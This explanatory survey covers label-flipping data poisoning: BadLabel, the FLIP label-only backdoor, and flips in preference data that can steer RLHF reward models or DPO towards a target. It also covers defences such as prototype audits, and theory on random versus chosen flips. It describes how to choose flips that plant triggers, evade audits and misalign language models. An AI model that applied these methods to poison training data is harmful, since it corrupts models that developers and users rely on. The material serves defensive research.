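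An attacker who can flip 60% of the labels doesn't need optimisation, because flipping labels from each class to one other class would do similar damage. BadLabel has a clearer advantage below 50%, where evenly spread flips do little harm. At 40%, DivideMix reached 95.08% accuracy with uniform noise and 58.44% with BadLabel.

The attack also works when the victim's network differs from the surrogate. Zhang, Song and colleagues generated the flips with the ResNet and then trained a 40-layer DenseNet on them. With 60% label noise, the DenseNet reached 39.87% accuracy under standard training and 11.68% under DivideMix, compared with 75.23% and 88.29% when the noise was uniform.

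The main limit is the number of labels the attacker must be able to change. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested nothing below 20%, or 10,000 labels, and their attacker also needs all the pictures and their correct labels. They warn that an attacker could do serious harm with a small number of such flips, but their experiments don't show this. If the one-for-one relationship between labels flipped and accuracy lost continued down to 2%, BadLabel would lower average accuracy by only about 2 points.

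### A defence that depends on the right setting

Robust DivideMix is a repaired version of DivideMix. BadLabel's wrong labels have low losses early in training, but those losses rise sharply after a small change to the labels. Robust DivideMix therefore moves each label one step in the direction that increases its loss, then recalculates the losses. The wrong labels then tend to have higher losses than the right ones, so the method can select a mostly correct starting set.

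This may work because of how the formula sets the new label. With cross-entropy, the step adds most to the class with the lowest probability, so a large enough step makes that class the new label. The loss is then highest where the network was most confident. Early in training under BadLabel, the network is most confident about the clear pictures, which are the ones the attacker relabelled.

Confidence normally indicates a correct label, though, so the same test should reduce accuracy when the noise is ordinary. Raising the step size from 0.2 to 1.0 did lower the average accuracy under uniform noise, from 86.5% to 70.1%. Zhang, Song and colleagues used 0.2 for ordinary noise on CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 1.0 for BadLabel, depending on the share of wrong labels. At 60% BadLabel, a step of 1.0 gave the 76.47% in the table, but 0.8 gave 50.52% and 1.5 gave 40.95%. An engineer who does not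 know the kind or amount of noise would struggle to choose the right value. Even with the best-known settings, accuracy was only 27% when 80% of the labels were wrong.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

BadLabel lowers accuracy across the whole test set, so an engineer with correctly labelled test pictures would notice the drop. FLIP, the backdoor attack of Jha and colleagues, leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly unaffected. In their main experiment, the network classified trucks as deer when the picture contained the trigger, a pattern of faint stripes.

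An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels because a picture and its label affect training only through the change they cause in the parameters. If some set of clean pictures with wrong labels changes the parameters in the same way as pictures with the trigger, training on it produces nearly the same network. A linear model with two features, which is not in the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose the trigger affects only the first feature, and a conventional backdoor would push the weights for "deer" in the direction (1, 0). One clean picture of a truck has features (0.3, 1) and another has (0.3, −1). Relabelling both as deer pushes the weights by (0.3, 1) + (0.3, −1) = (0.6, 0), which is the same direction. Each picture alone would also change the weight on the second feature, but the two changes cancel.

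FLIP finds such combinations by trajectory matching, a technique from work on compressing training sets. The attacker first trains "expert" networks with a conventional backdoor, adding images of trucks that carry the trigger and the label "deer" to the training data, and saves the networks' parameters during training. The attacker uses these experts only to choose labels and never gives them to the victim.

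Next, the attacker takes a saved set of parameters and compares two training steps from it. One step uses the expert's batch, including the pictures with the trigger. The other uses the same pictures without the trigger, with labels that the attacker can adjust. The mismatch is

(distance between the two end points)² / (distance the expert moved)².

The mismatch between the two steps is 0 if both end in the same place, and 1 if the second step doesn't move the parameters. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce this mismatch at many points along the experts' training.

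The adjusted labels are lists of probabilities, so the attacker must turn them into ordinary labels. They flip the labels of the pictures where the probability of a wrong class most exceeds that of the true one, up to the flip budget. Nothing restricts these flips to trucks relabelled as deer. However, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) found that 1,297 of a set of 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 had the new label "deer".

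### How well the backdoor works

Attack success here is the share of triggered test trucks that the network labels "deer". For comparison, Jha and colleagues also relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer. The table gives averages over ten 32-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Without any flips, clean accuracy was 92.38% and attack success was 0.1%.

| Flipped labels | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, random trucks | Attack success, random trucks |
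|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 chosen flips, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points (1.8 in the paper's abstract). Relabelling 1,000 random trucks lowered it almost as much, but choosing the flips raised attack success by about 83 points. An engineer who saw accuracy of about 91% could easily blame careless labelling. Random relabelling reached 94.9% success with all 5,000 trucks, but only because the network then classified nearly every truck as a deer, and clean accuracy fell to 83%.

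Choosing the trucks whose pixels most resembled the trigger gave 17.9% success at 1,000 flips, about as bad as choosing at random. A picture's usefulness therefore depends on how it combines with the others to change the network's parameters, not simply on how striped it looks.

The attack's success rate depends on the trigger. With small patches in the four corners of the image, 300 flips gave a success rate of 95.3%, while 1,500 flips gave 29.9% with a trigger that changed three pixels.

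### What the attacker has to know

The attacker does not need to know the victim network's random starting parameters or the order in which it sees the data, since the attacker's experts differ from it in both. Flips designed for a 32-layer ResNet also worked on an 18-layer one, with 98.0% success at 1,500 flips. The attack was weaker on VGG-19, where 1,000 flips reached only about 48% success whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. When the victim trained only the last layer of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, 1,500 flips reached 40% success.

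Access to the training images matters more. The next figures are for an attacker who had only part of the training set and flipped 1,000 labels.

| Share of the training set the attacker holds | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 96.6% |

A crowd worker who sees a few hundred pictures therefore couldn't carry out this attack alone, but a labelling firm that holds the whole set could. The attack also needs little computing power. With only one expert model, it reached a 98.0% success rate at 1,000 flips, and Jha and colleagues estimate that such an attack takes just under an hour on one graphics processor.

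The attack is harder to spot when a teacher network supplies the labels as probabilities. A conventional backdoor in the teacher didn't pass to the student, which gave the attacker's chosen label to only 0.2% of pictures containing the trigger. But the attacker can blend each true label with the label that FLIP recommends. When the true label had 80% of the weight, attack success was 99.0% and clean accuracy was 91.0%. The true class is always the most probable in such a blend, so checking only each picture's top class would find no errors.

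### Other chosen flips

FLIP needs elaborate optimisation because its trigger is absent from the training pictures. An attacker who can choose the trigger can use a feature the pictures already contain. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a generative network to find natural image features that are easy to separate from the rest of the data. The attacker then relabels a very small number of pictures to tie the feature to the wrong label. The pictures with the feature form a distinct group, so the flips work like other bunched errors. Xu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point across six datasets and that the attack survived most existing defences.

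Some attacks use no trigger. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker relabels trucks as cars in the training set of a sound classifier. Flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the set, made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. According to the paper, trucks make up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck can lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points.

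These figures are hard to reconcile, though. The training set has about 9,600 examples, so 48 flips would relabel only about a sixth of the trucks, well short of a majority. Flipping two or four times as many made no difference to the success rate. If the classifier had recognised most trucks before the attack, overall accuracy should also have fallen by nearly 3 points, unless chance differences between runs hid the drop. The classifier may already have been missing many trucks, so the experiment is weak evidence that so few flips can make a network misclassify a class it had learned well. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes the smallest number of flips that changes a given prediction, for certain networks and ensembles.

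### Finding the flipped labels

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP against three existing defences, which look for suspicious groups in the features of a network trained on the flipped labels. With 1,000 flips and the striped trigger, two left attack success above 96%. The third, SPECTRE, which uses statistics designed to resist contaminated data, reduced it to 1.3%.

Dey and Islam, whose study appeared this month, asked why such defences struggle. They held the test fixed and changed only the features. For each picture, the test finds the 20 pictures with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label. They scored it by the probability that a flipped picture looks more suspicious than an unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the results were:

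- 0.546 with the features of the network trained on the flipped labels;
- 0.967 with the features of DINOv2, a public image network that learned without labels;
- 0.995 with the features of a network of the victim's design trained on the correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

A network that has fitted the flipped labels represents the relabelled dogs as similar to cats, so their wrong labels look correct when compared with their neighbours' labels. The network's losses were more useful for finding the flips, but to catch 90% of them by deleting the highest-loss pictures, a defender would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled ones.

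Dey and Islam then deleted suspicious pictures and retrained the network. Their best method, a prototype audit, compares each picture's DINOv2 features with the average features of each class and flags pictures that match another class better than the one they are labelled as. They used 1,500 flips and averaged their results over three runs.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
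|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Attack success cannot fall to zero for dog to cat, because even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. After the audit, attack success was still much higher than that, and about a quarter of the attack also survived for cat to dog and automobile to truck. This is probably because flipped labels are harder to spot between similar classes. At least half the neighbours of 265 training dogs are cats, so the label "cat" would not look wrong on those dogs, whereas no truck has that many deer among its neighbours.

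A defence that ranks flipped pictures better does not always produce a safer network. In the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher detection score than the prototype audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of pictures, the attack success rate was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit in that run. The detection score averages over the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the pictures at the top.

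An attacker who knows about the audit can also choose flips that avoid it. The prototype audit then caught only 1.4% of the flips, while the cruder neighbour count caught 58.5%. But avoiding the audit made the backdoor much weaker. After the audits deleted 5% of the data, these evasive attacks succeeded on 14% to 24% of the dogs with the trigger. Without the deletions, their success rates would have been only 4 to 5 points higher. Dey and Islam's evasive attacker could choose which pictures to relabel but did not repeat the trajectory matching with the audit in mind, so a more thorough attacker might weaken the backdoor less.

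All of these tests used CIFAR-10, one network design and the striped trigger. DINOv2 sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into the right classes with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours, without any training on them. It might not group medical scans or satellite images as well, which would give the audit much less information.

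## Do pretrained and language models respond to wrong labels in the same way?

Most of the image classifiers discussed so far started from random parameters and learned everything from their labelled pictures. Developers of language systems usually pretrain a model first, training it on a large amount of text to predict hidden or upcoming words, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A pretrained model already represents similar texts in similar ways, so it needs to learn less from the labels. It tends to tolerate random wrong labels well, but it still learns errors that follow a pattern. Training on wrong answers can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated questions.

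### BERT with random errors and with word-list errors

BERT is an early pretrained language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, gave random wrong labels to 70% of 108,000 news articles in four classes. Accuracy on correctly labelled test articles fell by only about 10%. The right label was still the most common one in each class, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong label. But the result depended on stopping training early. When they trained BERT for longer, it memorised the wrong labels and test accuracy fell sharply, as in networks trained from scratch.

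They also fine-tuned BERT on news in Hausa and Yorùbá, where software had assigned the labels with word lists. For example, a text that named an African country or capital got the label "Africa", so a report on a football match in Nairobi could be labelled "Africa" instead of "sport". Similar reports could get the same wrong label, so BERT can learn the faulty rule itself. About 50% of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. Under random noise, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one more than 90% of the time, even at 70% noise. The word-list errors were much harder to tell apart from correct labels by their loss.

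This isn't a controlled comparison of random and systematic errors, because the Hausa set is in a different language, with five classes and only 2,045 training texts. A small dataset could make any errors more harmful. Methods for coping with noisy labels, including Co-teaching, didn't help much. The best beat plain fine-tuning by less than 4% under random noise and less than 1.5% under word-list noise.

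### Wrong answers in training data

A language model can memorise wrong answers and still work out the right ones for new questions. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the additions a random wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By the end of training, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also solved nearly all of 10,000 new additions. (These figures cover the first digit of each answer, which mostly decides the rest.)

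The network learned the pattern before the errors. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for almost all the wrongly labelled additions, although the training data never contained those correct answers. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Liu and Lu saw the opposite order on modular arithmetic, but with full-batch training.

Du and colleagues then examined how the network processes additions whose wrong answers it has memorised. They used the logit lens, which reads off the answer that an intermediate layer would give if it were the last one. At layer 2, the answer was the correct digit for about 50% of these additions and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the network seems to work out the correct sum and then replace it with the memorised answer.

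Another experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which a network can answer by first identifying the mentor. A network could give a memorised wrong answer without knowing who the mentor is, but when Du and colleagues erased the information about the mentor from the network's internal state, it became noticeably worse at giving that answer. Memorisation appears to reuse the steps that the network learned for reasoning, which would explain why it does little damage to those steps. Only 2% to 10% of the answers in these experiments were wrong, and Du and colleagues expect the network to stop generalising at higher rates. They also trained their networks from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretrained models.

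Experiments differ on how much incorrect fine-tuning data harms a pretrained model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small model, on worked solutions in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% contained flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Accuracy declined steadily beyond 25%, but fell by at most 0.09, even when every solution was flawed. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that 10% incorrect data dramatically reduced the performance and safety of GPT-4o, a much larger model, and that the model became "catastrophically unreliable" once less than half the data was correct.

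In one study, GPT-4o answered nearly all the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so wrong data could only make it worse, whereas Gemma-2B in the other study still had room to improve. The flawed solutions used to train Gemma-2B also came from a larger model and may have contained many sound steps. In some cases, solutions with wrong final answers improved Gemma-2B more than correct ones written by people.

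How wrong the answers are matters as well as how many are wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used a model to rewrite solutions three times, making them more wrong each time. Each solution was scored for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the solutions were sorted into groups with 1,672 different questions each. Qwen2.5-7B was then fine-tuned on each group. The more wrong the answers, the more misaligned the model became, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Its loss of general ability did not follow the same order, so an engineer who checked only its answers to standard test questions could miss the misalignment.

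None of these fine-tuning studies compares randomly placed wrong answers with the same number chosen for their effect, a comparison the FLIP experiments made on CIFAR-10.

### Random labels in prompts

A language model can also learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so a wrong label in the examples has no effect once the prompt is gone.

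*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones reduced performance only slightly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports clearer limits from a test of LLaMA-2-70B on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy stayed about the same until 60% of the examples had random labels, but the probability of the correct answers fell even at 20%, the smallest share tested. With two classes, about 70% of the labels would still be correct when 60% are random.

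The effect of wrong labels in a prompt also depends on which examples have them. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that random labels had no significant effect with six examples in the prompt. It attributes this to the labels providing only weak information about the task. But *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a significant drop in performance on almost all datasets when the examples were chosen to resemble the test input. A model probably relies more on the labels of examples similar to the question, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

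This suggests that an attacker should put wrong labels on the examples most similar to the inputs they want to affect. None of these studies tested this by comparing wrong labels placed that way with the same number placed at random.

### Random flips in preference data

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to give the chosen responses higher scores, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. A label flip here swaps the chosen and rejected responses.

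Reward models usually give the probability of choosing one response over another as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between their scores. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, which gives *d* = 2.2. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, A wins only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons, and the score difference falls to 0.66. The reward model should still rank A above B, as it should at any random flip rate below 50%.

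Experiments mostly agree. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin found that reward models of several sizes hardly lost accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, though they became less confident in their rankings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements on chatbot responses. Flipping 10% of the pairs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin halved when about 16% of the pairs were flipped for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. In the example above, it would halve at 19%.

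The lost margin can matter when a reward model is used to choose between responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, picked the ones that a reward model trained on flipped labels scored highest, and judged them with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Yet even at 50%, the first model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

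DPO seems to be more sensitive to wrong labels than reward-model accuracy is. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, report that the quality of a language model trained with DPO fell steadily as they raised the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports sharp drops in DPO's accuracy when the chance of a flip depended on the preference pair.

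Systematic errors are not always more harmful than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on rated responses. It scored 0.843 on RewardBench without noise, 0.804 with 25% random labels and 0.757 with 50%. When the ratings were shifted systematically instead, it scored between 0.808 and 0.846 at every level, probably because moving all the ratings the same way mostly preserves which response is rated higher.

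### Chosen flips in preference data

Wu also tested whether it matters which pairs are flipped. He trained reward models with 30% of the pairs flipped, either those with the largest margins or those with the smallest, where the choice was close. The table shows the share of 8,552 test pairs on which DeBERTa preferred a different response than it did after training on unflipped labels.

| Pairs swapped | Share swapped | Test pairs with a changed preference |
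|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 11% |
| Random | 30% | 20% |
| Largest margins | 30% | 23% |
| Smallest margins | 30% | 40% |
| Random | 50% | 44% |

Swapping the labels on close calls did about twice as much damage as swapping the same number at random, and almost as much as randomising every label. These swaps also did much more damage to Gemma-2-2B. This is the clearest comparison of random and selected flips in preference data, although Wu chose the pairs with a simple ranking and did not target a particular behaviour.

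The result is hard to reconcile with BadLabel, which did its damage by flipping the labels of the clearest images. Wu attributes the result to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The attacks also differ because BadLabel can assign an image the least plausible of ten classes, while a preference flip can only reverse a choice.

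Flips are also hardest to notice when the two responses have similar scores. Luo and colleagues prove that if each pair has one label, which is equally likely to be flipped or honest, even someone who knows the true score difference *d* will wrongly judge whether the label was flipped at least 1/(1 + e^|*d*|) of the time. This bound is 10% at *d* = 2.2 and 50% at *d* = 0. Annotators may not notice when their own choices are flipped. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choices, and in 200 cases showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps.

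An attacker with a specific goal can do more than flip the labels of closely matched pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes random annotation errors from flips that an attacker selects, within a budget, to push a model towards a target. It mainly studies log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. For pair *i*, let *vᵢ* be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The pair's gradient is β(σ − 1)*vᵢ*, where β is a constant and σ is the probability that DPO's formula gives to the labelled preference. A flip reverses the sign of *vᵢ* and turns σ into 1 − σ, so the gradient becomes βσ*vᵢ*. The flip therefore changes the gradient by β*vᵢ*, whatever the model's parameters are.

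The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts and pick flips whose effects add up. Suppose the attacker wants to change how the model treats one feature, and *vᵢ* is equally often +0.1 and −0.1 for that feature. The effects of a thousand random flips mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2. A thousand flips all with the value +0.1 add up to 100, about 32 times as much.

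The shift is constant only in this simple kind of model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also derives an exact formula for other models, but in those the effect of a flip generally changes with the parameters, so an attacker would have to estimate it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) is also theoretical, and works out the smallest number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target.

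An attacker could also reverse the preferences on one subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that finds the preference pairs about a target topic and flips some or all of them, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. Image networks reproduce this kind of clustered error. None of these four papers measures how much more damage optimised flips do to a full-sized language model than the same number of random flips.

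### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Weak-to-strong training directly tests whether models copy systematic errors more than random ones. A small model, the supervisor, labels examples and makes some mistakes. A larger pretrained model, the student, is then fine-tuned on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) introduced this set-up to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

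A student model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can be scored by how much it recovers of the performance gap between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels. In one image experiment, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 63.7% when trained on correct labels and 60.7% when trained on the supervisor's labels, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points, or about 58%. With language models from the GPT-4 family, students recovered more than 20% of the gap on standard language tasks even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On the preference data for ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10%.

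The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of new examples, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of the examples. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many cases. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

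Burns and colleagues ran a controlled test of which supervisor errors a student copies, using linear classifiers on a set of science questions. The student used all the features that a GPT-4-family model computes for each question, while each supervisor used only some of them, so the student could imitate any supervisor exactly.

- When the labels came from such a supervisor, the student did not do much better than the supervisor and copied most of its errors.
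- When they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were equally inaccurate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student ended up close to that supervisor's own accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues repeated the comparison with full language models, keeping the error rate fixed but varying which labels were wrong. They flipped random labels, the labels of the longest or shortest questions, or the labels that a strong model was most or least confident about. The results varied widely. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, but with random flips they often kept improving throughout training without fitting the errors. In an extreme case, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every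 question, which made it trivial to copy. The students then recovered about 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original questions.

Theory gives a simple account of this for linear students. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's error into a part the student's features can represent and a part they cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second. In their example, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but their students have errors of 3 and 6, depending on which part holds most of the supervisor's error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear regression, where the student copies the teacher's errors one for one along the directions it learns and suppresses them elsewhere. As in the linear model of early learning, little of a random error falls along the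 directions the student learns.

Li and Cai's result assumes that the student's features stay fixed, so it applies better to training a new last layer than to fine-tuning a whole model. It also implies that two sets of supervisors can give identical answers on any amount of unlabelled data even though developers should trust one set and not the other. Developers can tell them apart only by using correct labels.

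## How much does tolerance of random labels tell a defender about an attacker?

Tolerance of random labels tells a defender little about an attacker, because a noise experiment measures the average effect of many possible sets of flips, and an attacker needs only one set that works. A network that still recognises digits when random labels outnumber labels guaranteed to be correct by a hundred to one could therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who changes 2% of the labels. Rolnick and colleagues limited their claims to non-adversarial noise.

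### The average set of flips and the worst one

Let *e*(*F*, *x*) be 1 if a network trained with the set of flips *F* misclassifies the test input *x*, and 0 if it classifies it correctly. With a budget of *r* flips, we can measure the harm in three ways:

- random noise: the average over random *F* of [ the average over *x* of *e*(*F*, *x*) ];
- a broad attack: the maximum over *F* of [ the average over *x* of *e*(*F*, *x*) ];
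- a targeted attack: the average over *x* of [ the maximum over *F* of *e*(*F*, *x*) ].

The broad attacker picks one set of flips to do the most damage across all the test inputs, while the targeted attacker picks a separate set for each input. Random noise never does more harm than the worst broad attack, which never does more harm than the worst targeted one.

A simple classifier shows how much these measures can differ. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* analyses a two-class model in which every training example adds a fixed amount to the score for a test picture. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than half the total. The attack that needs the fewest flips therefore starts with the examples that have the largest contributions.

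Suppose there are 50,000 training examples. The 100 that most resemble the test picture contribute 1 each to the prediction, and the other 49,900 contribute 0.001 each, for a total of 149.9. An attacker who flips 75 of the similar examples changes the prediction, because 75 is just over half the total. Random flips would have to cover about half the training set to do the same. A random set of 1,000 flips includes only two of the similar examples on average, and the probability that it includes at least 75 is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁵.

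The average harm to this picture from 1,000 random flips is therefore practically zero, but the worst choice of labels guarantees an error. There are about 10²¹²⁷ sets of 1,000 labels out of 50,000, so more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them change the prediction. In general, the worst harm can be as large as the average harm multiplied by the number of possible sets, so a small average places no useful limit on it.

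Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, tested targeted attacks on a network whose last layer they had trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish from the Dogfish dataset. For more than 99% of the test pictures, they could change the network's answer by flipping at most 23 of the training labels (1.3%). They describe their attacks as rudimentary, so fewer flips may be enough.

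### Noise models in learning theory

Learning theory distinguishes kinds of noise by how much an adversary controls. The definitions below are for two classes, with noise rate η.

| Noise model | How labels go wrong | What is known to be learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Every label flips with the same probability η, below 1/2 | The correct rule to any accuracy, if it comes from a collection with finite VC dimension. The data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2η)² |
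| Massart noise | An adversary sets the flip probability for each input, but never above η, which is below 1/2 | The best rule, with enough data and unlimited computing. Without assumptions about the inputs, known fast algorithms for linear classifiers guarantee only an error of about η |
| Malicious noise | Chance selects a share η of the examples, and an adversary replaces their inputs and labels with anything | No method can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however much data it has |

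Random classification noise at η = 40% multiplies the data needed by about 25, but enough data still overcomes it. Under Massart noise, the correct label remains the more likely one on every input. A label-flipping attacker can break that limit by relabelling every picture in a small group, which makes the flip probability there 100%.

Malicious noise limits how accurate any learning method can be. Suppose the adversary controls 5% of the training set, and one group of similar pictures makes up 5.26% of the honest data. Those honest pictures make up 0.95 × 5.26% ≈ 5% of the training set. The adversary adds the same number of pictures from that group, but gives them the opposite label. No method can tell from an even split which label is right, so any method may get the whole group wrong.

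An attacker who sees the whole set before choosing which labels to flip can do more. Flipping 5% of all labels is enough to flip half the labels in a group that holds 10% of the data, which again leaves an even split. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites two earlier analyses of attackers like these. Sloan (1995) worked out when learning is still possible under label-flipping attacks, and Bshouty and colleagues (2002) did the same for attackers who replace whole examples.

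The theory also limits how many errors an attacker can cause overall. Suppose a developer has a collection of classifiers that includes the correct rule, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. If the attacker flipped a share η of the labels, the correct rule disagrees with that share. The chosen classifier disagrees with no more than that, so the two can differ on at most 2η of the training pictures. Flipping 2% of the labels therefore causes errors on at most 4% of the training pictures, and the result carries over to new pictures if the collection is simple enough. Networks that can fit any labels are not simple enough. Even where the bound holds, all the errors could fall on one small group of pictures.

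### Assumptions that an attacker can break

The reassuring results about random flips depend on four assumptions:

- **The flips are unrelated to the pictures.** An attacker can instead put the same wrong label on many similar pictures.
- **The correct label is still the most common one.** In a small, distinct group of pictures, an attacker can reverse this with a few dozen flips.
- **The network learns the errors late.** BadLabel chooses flips that the network learns early.
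- **Average accuracy reveals the harm.** FLIP planted a working backdoor with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Does the capacity to memorise make networks easy to poison?

Some readers conclude the opposite, that networks must be easy to poison because they can fit anything. Zhao and colleagues argue that deep networks can memorise "outliers or poisoned samples" and still do well on clean data, which helps attackers hide behaviour that only a trigger activates. The random-label experiments, which show that ordinary networks can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels, seem to support this.

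A network's capacity explains how it can fit flipped labels, but not how much harm they do. In the FLIP experiments, chosen flips planted a reliable backdoor and the same number of random flips did not, even though the network design, and so the capacity, was the same. A backdoor also has to work on new pictures, so the network must learn a pattern that many flipped examples support together, rather than just memorise each flip separately.

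Low capacity does not protect a classifier either. In the Dogfish attack, only a linear layer on top of fixed features was trained, yet a few chosen label flips changed almost every prediction. Such a model cannot memorise arbitrary labels the way a full deep network can, but it is still affected by flips on examples that resemble the test picture.

### A malware study that flipped labels at random

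Some researchers test random flips and call the result robustness to an attack. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families, with between 10% and 100% of the labels flipped. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, kept nearly all its accuracy with up to 60% of labels flipped, lost a little at 70%, and collapsed beyond that. A multilayer perceptron did slightly better. They suggest that where attacks are likely, developers might accept slightly lower accuracy to get a more robust model.

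However, the flips were random and in the same proportion within each family. The experiment therefore tested tolerance of noise and excluded the concentrated flips that a real attacker would probably use. The plurality argument can explain much of the result. If the flipped labels were spread evenly over the six other families, even with 70% flipped, 30% of each family would keep the correct label and each wrong label would make up less than 12%.

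Overall accuracy is also a poor measure on this dataset, because four of the seven families make up only 3% of the programs. The smallest, Harebot, has 53 programs. An attacker who wanted Harebot to pass as another family could relabel all 53, or 0.7% of the data, and lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.7 points. The study does not test this kind of attack, so its ranking of models may not hold under one.

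### What a defender can conclude from noise tolerance

Tolerance of random labels is good evidence that a network can withstand an attacker who cannot choose which pictures to mislabel. For example, a dishonest crowd worker who gives random answers to randomly assigned pictures produces nearly uniform noise, and most networks can tolerate a few such workers.

An attacker must also flip many labels to do broad damage, and an attack like BadLabel probably can't ruin a classifier by flipping only 1% or 2% of the training labels. An isolated wrong label usually does little harm unless the attacker can also alter the inputs.

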